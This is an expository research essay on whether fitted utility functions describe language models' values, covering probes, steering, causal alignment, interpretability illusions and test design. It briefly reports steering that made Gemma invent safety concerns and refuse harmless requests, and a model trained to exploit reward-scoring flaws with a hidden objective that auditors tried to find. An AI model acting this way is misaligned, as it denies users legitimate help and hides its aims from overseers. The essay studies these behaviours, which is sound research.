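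Chawla and colleagues use the mixture only to describe a model's judgments as if they came from several rankings, without implying any mechanism. They do suggest that several rankings might arise because models learn from text by people with incompatible values, and they call the result a "parliament of thoughts". The better predictions don't establish that explanation. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several rankings, and that nobody has independently validated the rankings they found.

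The factual questions also show that a model's answers can fit several rankings without reflecting several values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city size fitted a mixture in which Denver was 41st in the most common ranking and third in some others. Population is a matter of fact, so the model seems to be consistently confused about Denver rather than holding competing values. Some of the apparent disagreement about moral dilemmas could be confusion too.

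Cycles could also come from a respondent who always compares options in the same way but has no overall ranking, like the one who adds up relative differences across three attributes. That respondent makes all three choices in a cycle every time, so the probabilities of those choices add up to 3. Under any mixture of rankings, they add up to at most 2, because a single ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices. A researcher could therefore rule out every mixture by finding a cycle whose probabilities reliably add up to more than 2.

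### Changing the question

A utility function that describes a model's values should fit the model's answers to more than one kind of question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with prices in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They described a traveler or tenant to six models and asked two kinds of question: what is the most this person would pay for an item, and how much would one offer's price have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another offer?

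Suppose a model says that the person would pay $300 for a hotel room listed at $200, and $260 for another listed at $180. The first offer leaves the person $100 better off and the second $80, so the second would have to become $20 cheaper to match the first. If the model says $60 when asked directly, no single set of dollar values fits its answers. (These figures are invented.)

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers, so random variation explains little of the disagreement. For each model, they could reject a single set of dollar values in at least some cases. The best-fitting values missed the answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favored opposite offers. The models were judging someone else's preferences,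 so the study doesn't directly concern their own values. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and Ford and colleagues did not test whether people are more consistent than the models.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, returned to the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used. They rewrote 100 of them in seven versions, from least to most desirable, and compared each version with 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. As a version improves, the model should choose it at least as often against the same rival. The share of comparisons in which the rate never fell was:

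| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning helped a great deal, but a larger model was not always more consistent. The scores show that a formula can predict choices between fixed outcomes while the model responds unreliably to the features that supposedly make those outcomes good. They don't show that the models' preferences are mostly incoherent, because the test is strict. A single small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure, so a model with a 10% chance of a dip at each of the six steps would pass only 53% of the time.

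Consistency also depends on what the models are comparing. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models choosing between investment portfolios scored at or near perfect on tests of transitivity and of preferring more to less. Portfolios have explicit numbers to compare, while the outcomes that Ajayi and colleagues used mostly differed in kind.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) kept the outcomes the same and changed the task. Five models compared 50 outcomes, first with no stated task and then while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Mazeika and colleagues had already shown that utilities barely change when the question appears in another language, with typing errors or after unrelated software logs. Those changes give a model no reason to answer differently, but a new task might.

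The broad order of outcomes was stable, with an average correlation of .96 between rankings from different tasks. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and these changes were common among outcomes involving human lives or animals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually ranked preventing one death above preventing changes to an AI system's own values or design. In school essays, it reversed that order for people from six of the seven world regions.

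Trhlik and colleagues also found that the ratio of two outcomes' utilities typically varied by a factor of about 2.5 between the tasks that gave the highest and lowest ratios. They call these ratios exchange rates, but Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates differently, from the numbers of lives at which two outcomes are equally good. The result therefore shows that the fitted utilities are unstable, but not how much the rate between American and Japanese lives would change from task to task.

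Such shifts don't prove that a model lacks stable values. A person might defend different priorities in a school essay and on Reddit because the readers expect different things. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the shifts reflect changes in the models' preferences or in their predictions of what the user wants. But the same doubt applies when the question states no task, because a model still has to predict what kind of answer the user expects. Researchers therefore can't treat the answers given without a stated task as the model's true values and all other answers as distortions.

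### What models say mattered most

Researchers can also ask a model about its priorities. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared the reasons models give with the ones their choices suggest. Models from four families chose between drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most.

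Freedman and Toni fitted a weighted sum to each language model's choices, much as Hoffman had done with clinical judges. If safety has a weight of 1 and one drug is two levels safer, safety gives that drug a 2-point advantage. They treated the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as its main driver. The weighted sums predicted 80.4% of held-out choices, but the attribute the language model named matched the main driver only 61.0% of the time.

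Some of these mismatches were close calls in which two attributes mattered almost equally. To test which account was better, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the weighted sum and the model's own account differed and removed one attribute from the description. Removing the attribute that the weighted sum identified changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. Hoffman had no such test for the judge whose reported weights differed from the fitted ones. Freedman and Toni's results favor the fitted weights, at least as a guide to which information affects the choice. They don't show that the model weighs and adds, since a heuristic that starts with the most important attribute could respond the same way.

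### Which reading survives?

If a utility function fits well, it is reasonable to treat it as a summary of how a model answers one kind of question in one setting, though the summary leaves out structure if the answers contain cycles. There is also good evidence for the broader claim that the model has dispositions, as long as these can depend on context. Saving lives ranks above receiving money in every setting that Trhlik and colleagues tried, and models repeatedly choose some tasks over others when they have to do the work. Finer comparisons, such as between lives in different countries, are much less reliable.

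The evidence that these utilities represent values that guide action is weaker. Preferences predict which tasks models choose and some of the advice they give, but nobody has shown that one utility function explains both these actions and the answers about kayaks and poverty. GPT-4o's answers imply that ten American lives are worth about one Japanese life. To find out whether GPT-4o would act on that rate, a researcher would have to let it control a relief budget and see whom it helps.

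## Does looking inside a language model settle the question?

Mazeika and others fitted their utilities to language models' answers. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also record every activation while the model answers a question and change any of them, which nobody can do with a human brain. They mainly use three methods, and each supports a different claim.

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of a network's activations, trained to predict some quantity. Suppose a language model reads descriptions of rescue plans, and a probe learns to predict the expected number of people saved. If the probe also works for new plans, the activations contain enough information to calculate that number as a weighted sum. But the probe does this calculation, and the model may never do it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides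 of neural networks, likewise urges caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

In *steering*, a researcher adds a chosen direction (a list of numbers, one for each activation) to the activations while the model runs. If the model's choices then change as predicted, this shows that adding the direction is enough to change them, but not that the model relies on that direction when nobody is steering it.

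A network could pass both tests without ever giving a plan an overall score. For example, it could store the logarithm of a plan's chance of success in one neuron and the logarithm of the number of people in another. To choose between two plans, it would compare them on each attribute and pick the plan favored by the larger difference. A probe that adds the two neurons would predict each plan's utility perfectly, even though the network never computes or stores that sum. Steering would also change its choices. Suppose the first plan has a 0.6 chance of saving 100 people and the second has a 0.5 chance of saving 150. The differences are +0.18 and −0.41, so the network chooses the second plan. If a researcher adds 0.2 to both neurons for the first plan, the differences become +0.38 and −0.21, and the network switches to the first plan.

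*Causal alignment* starts from a proposed algorithm and tests whether parts of the network play the roles of its variables. If the algorithm multiplies, a researcher might propose that certain activations hold the first plan's product, and test this as follows:

1. Show the network the pair above, with products of 60 and 75. It chooses the second plan.
2. Show it another pair, in which the first plan has a 0.3 chance of saving 300 people, and record the activations in question.
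3. Show it the original pair again, but replace those activations with the recorded ones.

If the activations hold the product, the network should now compare 90 with 75 and choose the first plan. If they hold only the chance of success, it should compare 0.3 × 100 = 30 with 75 and still choose the second. Swaps from other pairs can test other possibilities. A network that follows the relative-difference rule never computes a product for either plan, so swaps can distinguish that rule from multiplication, which researchers can't do from choices alone.

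### A preference vector in two models

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used probes and steering to look for something like a value signal. They gave pairs of tasks to two models with public weights, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and had each model choose which task to carry out. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They then used Mazeika's method to fit a utility for each task from the choices.

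They then showed each model one task at a time, recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, and trained a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict the utilities. They call the probe's list of weights the *preference vector*. These are the main results:

| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of held-out tasks | .867 | .943 |
| Correlation for topics left out of training | .834 | .872 |
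| Change in choices when steering at equal relative strength | 94 points | 6 points |

The probe might have relied on a task's topic or wording rather than the model's preferences. As a control, Gilg and colleagues trained a similar probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers describing its content. This second probe predicted the utilities less well, especially for new topics, which is some evidence that the activations contain more than a description of the task. But the encoder is smaller than either of the other two models, so its probe may have done worse only because its descriptions are worse.

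Changing the model's preferences while keeping the task the same is a better test. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and wrote an answer to each into the conversation. With no special instructions, Gemma's probe scored the harmless versions 4.52 higher on average. When Gemma was prompted to play a man who enjoys cruelty, the probe scored the harmful versions 1.15 higher. With the same instructions, the encoder's probe still scored the harmless versions higher, but the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01.

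That reversal did not occur in Qwen, or in Gemma when the researchers took the reading after the request and before the answer. In both cases the gap only narrowed. The encoder's scores can also reverse, as they did for true and false statements when the prompt included an order to lie.

Smaller changes to the prompt give broader support. In one test, the prompt described a person in ten sentences, and the researchers changed only the sentence about that person's interests, for example from loving talks about AI to finding them dull. The probe identified which of 50 tasks matched the changed sentence in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. It also predicted how the models' choices changed when prompts combined a love of mathematics with a hatred of cheese and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese.

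These results count against one version of the two-neuron example, in which a new persona only changes how later steps weigh a fixed set of attributes. If that were so, the probe's readings would stay the same. The readings change with the model's preferences, so the activations the probe reads must change too.

### Does Gemma normally use the preference vector?

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the preference vector to the activations for the words of one task and subtracting it from those for the other. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time at the strongest setting against it and about 99% of the time at the strongest setting in its favor. Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect. After seeing the results, they decided how wide a range of settings to report, but an effect this large doesn't depend on that choice.

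Steering also worked when Gemma was playing other characters. The researchers could make the cruel character choose helpful tasks, so the vector doesn't just make the model follow its persona instructions more closely.

So in Gemma, the vector carries information about preferences, and steering with it is enough to change choices. It is harder to show that Gemma uses the vector when nobody is steering. One reason for doubt is that the probe was most accurate at layer 32, while steering had its largest effect at layer 23 and almost none above layer 35.

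A plausible explanation for this mismatch is that the two methods also used different parts of the prompt. Steering changed the activations for the tasks' own words, while the probe read those at the marker that ends the user's message. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma evaluates the tasks as it reads them, then stores its choice at that marker. To test this, they replaced the marker's activations with ones recorded when the same two tasks appeared in the opposite order. At layers 28 to 34, this reversed the choice more than half the time. From layer 35 on, it almost never did, although a probe could still accurately read preferences there.

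Some of what the marker stores also seems to be a decision rather than a value. When the researchers swapped in activations from a prompt about two unrelated tasks, the choice still reversed about 31% of the time, compared with about 84% when the prompt was about the same two tasks. Those 31% can't reflect how much Gemma liked the original tasks, since neither was in the new prompt. The swapped activations seem to carry something more like an instruction to pick the first or second task.

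The strongest evidence that Gemma doesn't depend on the vector comes from removing it. Gilg and colleagues deleted that direction from the activations for every word, at several layers including 23, and Gemma made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. The same deletion would leave the imaginary two-neuron network with differences of +0.29 and −0.29 for the pair above, and it could not choose. Gemma must therefore have other information that is good enough to choose with.

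Gemma could normally use the preference vector and still manage without it if it stores the same preference in several directions, which would explain this result. When the researchers removed the vector and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted the utilities of similar tasks almost as well, but it did much worse on new topics. Gilg and colleagues also mention that removing one direction out of 5,376 might be too small a change to matter. But they found that removing a random direction changed between 4% and 25% of choices, which fits poorly with that explanation.

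The Qwen result shows that a probe can be accurate without giving a useful direction for steering. Qwen's probe was the more accurate of the two, but steering with it barely changed the model's choices, even at 40 times the strength. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each word through only some of its parts, which may make this kind of steering less effective. Qwen could still have a value signal that the method failed to reach.

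The vector also may not represent preference specifically. Adding it to all of Gemma's activations raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it made Gemma refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. A signal for "go ahead with this" could produce both effects and change which task the model picks, without measuring how good any outcome would be. Gilg and colleagues claim only that one direction predicts and controls choices, and that other directions also contain information about preferences. Their evidence supports this for Gemma, but it doesn't yet show that Gemma normally chooses by comparing two readings of this vector.

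### When an intervention creates the effect

Steering and swapping can also produce an effect by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an *interpretability illusion*. Suppose one neuron varies with the input but has no effect on anything later in the network. A second neuron would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Neither helps produce the network's behavior.

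Now let the activations of the two neurons be (0, 0) for one input and (2, 0) for another. The first neuron varies but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output, but its activation is always 0. If a researcher replaces both activations for the first input with those for the second, the output stays the same. If the researcher instead swaps only the component along the diagonal direction between the neurons, the activations become (1, 1), because the difference (2, 0) has a component of (1, 1) along that diagonal. The second neuron is now active, so the output changes.

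Makelov and colleagues found something close to this in a language model that had to fill in the right name in sentences about two people. They swapped the activations along one direction in one component. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), this reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while swapping the whole component gave −8% on the same scale. If the component normally carried the information, swapping all of it should have had a large effect too.

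In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. They also argued that the illusions found in practice were artifacts of how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the directions. The original results give the first objection some support. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a direction Makelov's team regarded as genuine also had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at the same place. A gap between the two effects is therefore a reason to suspect an illusion, but it doesn't prove there is one.

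How much the illusion matters depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to control a model can use either a dormant or an active pathway, but a dormant one would seriously mislead someone who wants to know how the model chooses on its own. Gemma's preference vector raises the same concern, since adding it changes nearly every choice while removing it changes almost none. A dormant pathway would produce that pattern, but so would an active signal with a backup.

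### Many explanations of a tiny network

Several explanations of a network may remain possible even with complete access to it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output to compute *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

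They first looked for *circuits*, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for every way of interpreting its neurons as logical operations (such as "both inputs are 1") that matched the activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

Two interpretations of a circuit from another of their networks show how such explanations conflict. Both agree about the first layer, where one neuron indicates that the inputs are not both 1 and another that they are both 0. They disagree about the next two neurons, here called P and Q, which feed the output. Each has three levels of activation:

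| Inputs | P | Q | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | middle | middle | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | low | high | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | high | low | 0 |

The first interpretation counts P as "on" when it is at the middle or high level, so P means "the inputs are the same", and the output neuron reverses P and ignores Q. The second interpretation counts Q as "on" only at the high level, so Q means "exactly one input is 1", and the output neuron copies Q and ignores P. Both interpretations give the right answer for every input, but they differ on which neuron carries the result.

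An intervention could distinguish between them by giving the network a 0 and a 1 while setting P to the level it has when both inputs are 1. The output should change to 0 if it depends only on P, and stay at 1 if it depends only on Q. The consistency test didn't include such cases, because this combination of P and Q never occurs on ordinary inputs.

Méloux and colleagues also used causal alignment, which does include interventions. In the first network, they tried two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for neurons that could serve as each algorithm's variables. They found 159 placements in which every swap produced the output that the algorithm required, including some for each algorithm. In the network with P and Q, they tried 56 formulas, and four passed, with 12 placements in all. The consistency test allowed far more interpretations of the same network, 114,230, but the two searches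 covered different candidates.

Some of these conflicts are mostly about wording. Two of the four formulas use the same neurons but give each neuron's signal the opposite meaning. For example, one formula has "neither input is 1" where the other has "at least one input is 1". Other conflicts are about the network itself. For a single formula, the variable "at least one input is 1" could be assigned to either of two neurons, and both assignments passed every test.

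Realistic networks have to do much more than handle four combinations of inputs, which may reduce the number of explanations that work, but their size may increase it. Méloux and colleagues found that networks trained to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Larger networks had more. When the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network of any size had only one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model, so it remains unknown how many explanations of its choices would pass.

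### Aligning any algorithm with any network

In those experiments, each variable of an algorithm corresponded to particular neurons. Language models seem to spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually let a mapping recombine the activations before they look for the variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this mapping can be any reversible function, causal alignment says nothing about the network. Under the following conditions, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs it:

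- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network already gives the correct answers.

A rough example shows why. Suppose a network chooses between rescue plans by the relative-difference rule, and a researcher wants to show that it multiplies. Each pair of plans produces its own pattern of activations, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can recognize the pair from the pattern, like a lookup table, and calculate the two products itself. After a swap, the mapping has to turn the altered products back into activations. For each choice, there is some pattern that produces it, so the mapping can supply a pattern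 that produces the choice the network would make if it multiplied. Every test then succeeds, although the mapping does the multiplication and the network does not. Anderson's argument about mental images relied on the same freedom to translate.

Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings on real networks, because a proof that such a mapping exists doesn't guarantee that anyone could find it. In one task, a language model read about Juana and Kristi and had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm determines the order in which the names appear, then picks the name that completes the sentence. With a complicated mapping, the swaps gave the algorithm's answer almost every time, even in untrained models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the mapping must have supplied the solution.

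With linear mappings, which can only form weighted sums, alignment was nearly perfect only for the fully trained model. During training, it roughly followed the model's own ability. This suggests that linear mappings reveal more about the network, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. A linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task.

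The complicated mappings did well on held-out sentences that used the same names as the training sentences, but poorly when all the names were new. As with models fitted to choices, a test on more data of the same kind was too easy.

### What should an explanation have to do?

One response to the theorem is to allow only simple mappings. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) see some merit in linear mappings, because later parts of a network can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. They know of no trained large language model that stores a variable of this kind in a non-linear way, though small networks sometimes do. But restricting the mappings would not solve the problem that Méloux's team found, because their mappings only checked whether a neuron's activation was above or below some level, and many conflicting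 explanations still passed. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help much either, since it would mean rejecting a completely different account just because it has one more neuron.

Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard as one way forward: an explanation must account for every component, including those it leaves out. Someone who says that the output neuron ignores Q would have to show that changing Q makes no difference. If the output depends on both P and Q, both interpretations in the example fail. A complete account of a language model would have to cover billions of parameters, but researchers can apply the standard in part. Removing the preference vector from Gemma was one such partial test, and it showed that an account of Gemma's choices based on the vector alone leaves out something important.

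Others would give up on finding a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists don't have to choose between them. They think the dispute over illusions is similarly about goals, since Wu's team had argued that explanations found by swapping are useful as long as they predict and control behavior. This is Hoffman's view of regression equations, extended to interventions. It is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model or predict its choices, but it means giving up the claim to have found the mechanism. The comparison with physics also covers only explanations that predict the same result for every intervention, and the two accounts of P and Q predict different results for a swap that anyone with access to the network could carry out.

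Geiger and colleagues defend a position between these. They accept that an unrestricted mapping shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because it lets someone control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they argue that such an implementation explains little unless it predicts what the network will do in new cases. For example, suppose a model decides whether a price lies between two numbers, and researchers find where it stores the result of each comparison. If the model uses a general algorithm, the same activations should play the same role when the price is in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The mappings that failed on new names do not meet this standard. Geiger and colleagues also say that the mappings in the theorem were very hard to learn, but in the main experiments on a small network this was true for only one of three algorithms.

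They also list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. The third condition is difficult to apply to values. If a network compares two faces, there is a fact about whether their expressions match, so its internal signal can be wrong. There may be no such fact about how much Gemma values a task beyond what it chooses and how it chooses. A researcher who defines the value by the choices can find the model misrepresenting it only by assuming that some of the choices are mistakes.

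Prediction in new cases is easier to test, and the preference vector's results are mixed. A probe trained on Gemma's default preferences correlated .24 with the cruel character's utilities, although Gemma's default utilities correlated −.15 with them. This prediction is weak, but better than assuming that the character shares Gemma's usual preferences. Gilg and colleagues then gave Qwen a sadistic character by further training instead of through a prompt alone. The original probe's readings correlated −.10 with the retrained model's utilities, while those of a new probe trained on that model's activations correlated .71. The retrained model's preferences were still readable, but the old probe would have been almost useless for monitoring them.

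## How can a test be designed to expose a wrong mechanism?

To expose a wrong mechanism, a researcher should look for questions on which the rival mechanisms predict different answers, because an answer that both make equally likely doesn't change the odds between them. If mechanism M makes an answer 90% likely and its rival R makes it 30% likely, each such answer multiplies the odds in favor of M by 3. Five independent answers of this kind multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243.

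The opposite answer would shift the odds more, dividing them by 7, because it is 70% likely under R and only 10% likely under M. Four answers for M and one against would therefore multiply the odds by 81/7, or about 12. If R was 100 times as likely as M beforehand, even five answers for M would raise its probability only to 71%. The answers may also not be independent, since a language model that misreads a question may misread it the same way all five times. If the first answer determines the other four, all five together multiply the odds by only 3.

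### Choosing the questions

In *adaptive design*, a computer works out before each question which one is likely to reveal the most:

1. List the rival models. Give each a starting probability, and give its adjustable numbers a range of plausible values.
2. For every question that the researcher could ask, calculate how likely each model makes each answer, averaged over those values.
3. Calculate how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about which model is right, and ask the question with the largest expected reduction.
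4. Update the probabilities of the models and of their adjustable numbers.
5. Repeat.

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is the probability that a given model is correct. Entropy is 1 bit when two models are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The value of a question is the current entropy minus the expected entropy after the answer. For two equally likely models, a question has a value of 0.71 bits if one model gives an answer a probability of .95 and the other gives it .05. The value falls to 0.30 bits if the probabilities are .9 and .3, and to 0 if both are .9.

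Averaging over the adjustable numbers matters because a flexible model can fit the answer to any single question. In the earlier example, a researcher modeled someone who follows the safety-first rule with a formula that raises each chance of success to a power c, then multiplies it by the number of people saved. This respondent prefers a 90% chance of saving 100 people to a 50% chance of saving 500, which the formula predicts if c is above 2.7. The next question could offer a 90% chance of saving 100 or an 82% chance of saving 101. The respondent chooses the second plan because the chances are within ten points of each other, but the formula predicts this only if c is below 0.11. No value of c fits both answers. The second question is informative mainly because the first has already ruled out low values of c.

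In *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung used the method to compare three formulas for how memory fades. Participants saw six words, read other words aloud for 1 to 40 seconds, and then recalled as many of the six as they could. The computer chose three delays for the first participant, used the results to choose three for the next, and so on through five people. The researchers ran this experiment four times.

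Two of the experiments favored the power formula, with final probabilities of .89 and .996. The other two were inconclusive, with no formula's probability above .53. Participants varied widely in how much they remembered. But the method used one person's results to choose the next person's questions and carried the estimates forward, as if everyone forgot at about the same rate. A researcher who studies values could make the same mistake by pooling people who care about different things.

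Choosing questions by calculation can still save a lot of work. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (2016) examined a classic experiment on how people learn categories, which researchers had designed by intuition to separate two theories. That experiment needed three times as many participants as a calculated design to provide all the information it could. A simpler approach is to choose all the questions in advance. In *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort*, researchers simulated people who followed each of three rival formulas and picked questions that the simulated people would answer differently.

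Adaptive design can only separate the models on the list. It also depends on the starting probabilities, a problem that *Knowing what to know* (2023) examines. For example, a researcher who was sure that c is close to 1 would ask about the plan that might save 500 people and, if the respondent refused it, would reject the formula without considering that c might be 3.

### Fitting in one setting and predicting another

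Held-out data usually come from the same setting as the data used for fitting. Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, point out that such data add almost nothing when samples are large, because two large samples from one setting are nearly identical. Their *generalization criterion* uses a second setting instead:

1. Divide the conditions into two sets. The first must be varied enough to estimate each model's adjustable numbers, and the second must contain cases on which the models disagree.
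2. Fit every model to the first set.
3. Check that the estimates are precise.
4. Without refitting, predict the results in the second set, and check that the models' predictions really differ.
5. Measure each model's errors in the second set.
6. Choose the model with the smallest errors.

They tried this on simulated choices between risky actions, generated from a formula that they had fitted to real students' choices. The first set had 17 conditions with small and medium payoffs, and the second had 12 with large ones. In the formula that generated the data, people choose less consistently when the difference between two actions depends heavily on luck. Only one of the three candidates included this principle. Lower numbers are better in both columns:

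| Candidate | Adjustable numbers | Fit to small and medium payoffs (AIC) | Error on large payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, without the principle | 1 | 841 | 6,420 |
| Flexible, without the principle | 6 | 45 | 74,216 |
| With the principle | 2 | 177 | 272 |

The flexible candidate fitted best but predicted worst. The candidate with the right principle won the test, even though it assumed that each extra dollar is worth the same, which was not true in the formula that generated the data.

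This test would also show that the formula with the power c describes the wrong mechanism. Suppose a researcher fits it to a safety-first respondent's choices between plans whose chances differ widely, and gets c = 3. The researcher then offers plans with similar chances, such as a 90% chance of saving 100 people and an 82% chance of saving 120. The formula scores them 72.9 and 66.2, so it predicts the first plan, but the respondent chooses the second.

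The criterion assumes that the model's parameters for a respondent stay the same in both settings. Someone who really multiplies might become more cautious when thousands of lives are at stake, and the right model would then fail. A defender of a wrong model can also blame its failure on changed parameters, so researchers should decide in advance which parameters may change.

### A coin and a planet

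A test can expose a wrong mechanism by changing the conditions so that competing explanations predict different behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents (programs that learn from rewards) to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past monsters and lava to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" both predicted the agents' behavior on new levels of this kind. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

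A score alone could have hidden this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way still got the relocated coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the 59% might suggest that the agent was trying to get the coin.

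More varied training largely solved the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected it wherever it was. On the original levels, those agents would have looked just like the others.

The second case concerns physics. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that also governs falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict simulated orbits, and it did so accurately even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet, to see how it would extend them. A network that already used something like Newton's law should have needed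 few examples. But this one predicted the forces poorly, and the law that best fit its predictions made no physical sense and varied with the data they used.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks that predict moves in the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that keeps track of the board should treat those sequences alike when it learns a new task. The networks instead tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both, and a network can predict legal moves without distinguishing such boards.

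The orbit result applies to one way of training a transformer. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how Vafa's team had encoded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, with nothing to indicate that neighboring bins are close together, and the network had learned only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues gave their own network continuous coordinates and added noise to its training examples. When this network could use a long history of positions, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. When it could use only the last few positions, it came to represent forces, as Newton did.

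While a planet's orbit is undisturbed, a network that computes forces from the latest positions and one that fits an ellipse to the whole history make similar predictions. If a passing star knocked the planet off course, the first network could soon predict the new path, while the second would go wrong. A test of values similarly needs cases that separate what the respondent supposedly cares about from whatever usually accompanies it.

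### Changing one component

A researcher can also disturb a single part of the proposed mechanism. This relies on *selective influence*, the assumption that a certain change affects one component and leaves the others alone. Conway and Gawronski relied on it when they gave people a second mental task and found that concern for outcomes fell while aversion to harm did not. The design has four steps:

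1. Name the components. Someone who multiplies has to read the chances, read the numbers of people and combine them.
2. Find a change that should affect only one of them. For example, show the chances briefly as sectors of a disc, but print the numbers of people clearly.
3. State in advance which measurements should change and which should not.
4. Check both kinds.

In this example, respondents should become worse at reporting the chances but no worse at reporting the numbers of people. If they get worse at both, the change has made the whole task harder, and the assumption fails.

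If the assumption holds, the researcher can look at choices. Suppose both plans have a 50% chance of success, and one would save 100 people and the other 500. A respondent who sees the discs only briefly might misread the chances as 65% for the smaller plan and 35% for the larger. A respondent who multiplies will compare 65 with 175 and still choose the larger plan. A respondent who follows the safety-first rule will see a gap of 30 points and choose the smaller plan. Blurring the chances should therefore cause many more mistakes among respondents who follow the safety-first rule than among those who multiply.

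### Planted values

Before trusting any of these tests, a researcher can try them on a system whose values are known. Model recovery does this with data simulated from the candidate formulas. A system that got its values through training is a harder trial, because its mechanism may not match any candidate. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring programs that developers use during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. They then asked four teams, who did not know about this objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could not see the model's weights or training data, did not.

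To test a method of fitting utilities, researchers could train each of several language models to follow a different set of exchange rates between lives in different countries. Other researchers, who did not know the rates, would then use the method to estimate them and predict how each model would spend a relief budget. If the method assigned similar rates to all the models, or predicted their spending badly, researchers should not trust it on a model whose values are unknown.

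Training can't guarantee that a model uses a particular mechanism. Agents in CoinRun were rewarded only for getting the coin, yet they learned to run to the end of the level. Similarly, a language model trained to choose the plan with the larger product may do so by adding logarithms instead of multiplying. A researcher who needs a known mechanism has to write the steps into a program and use it to simulate the choices.

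### Automating the search

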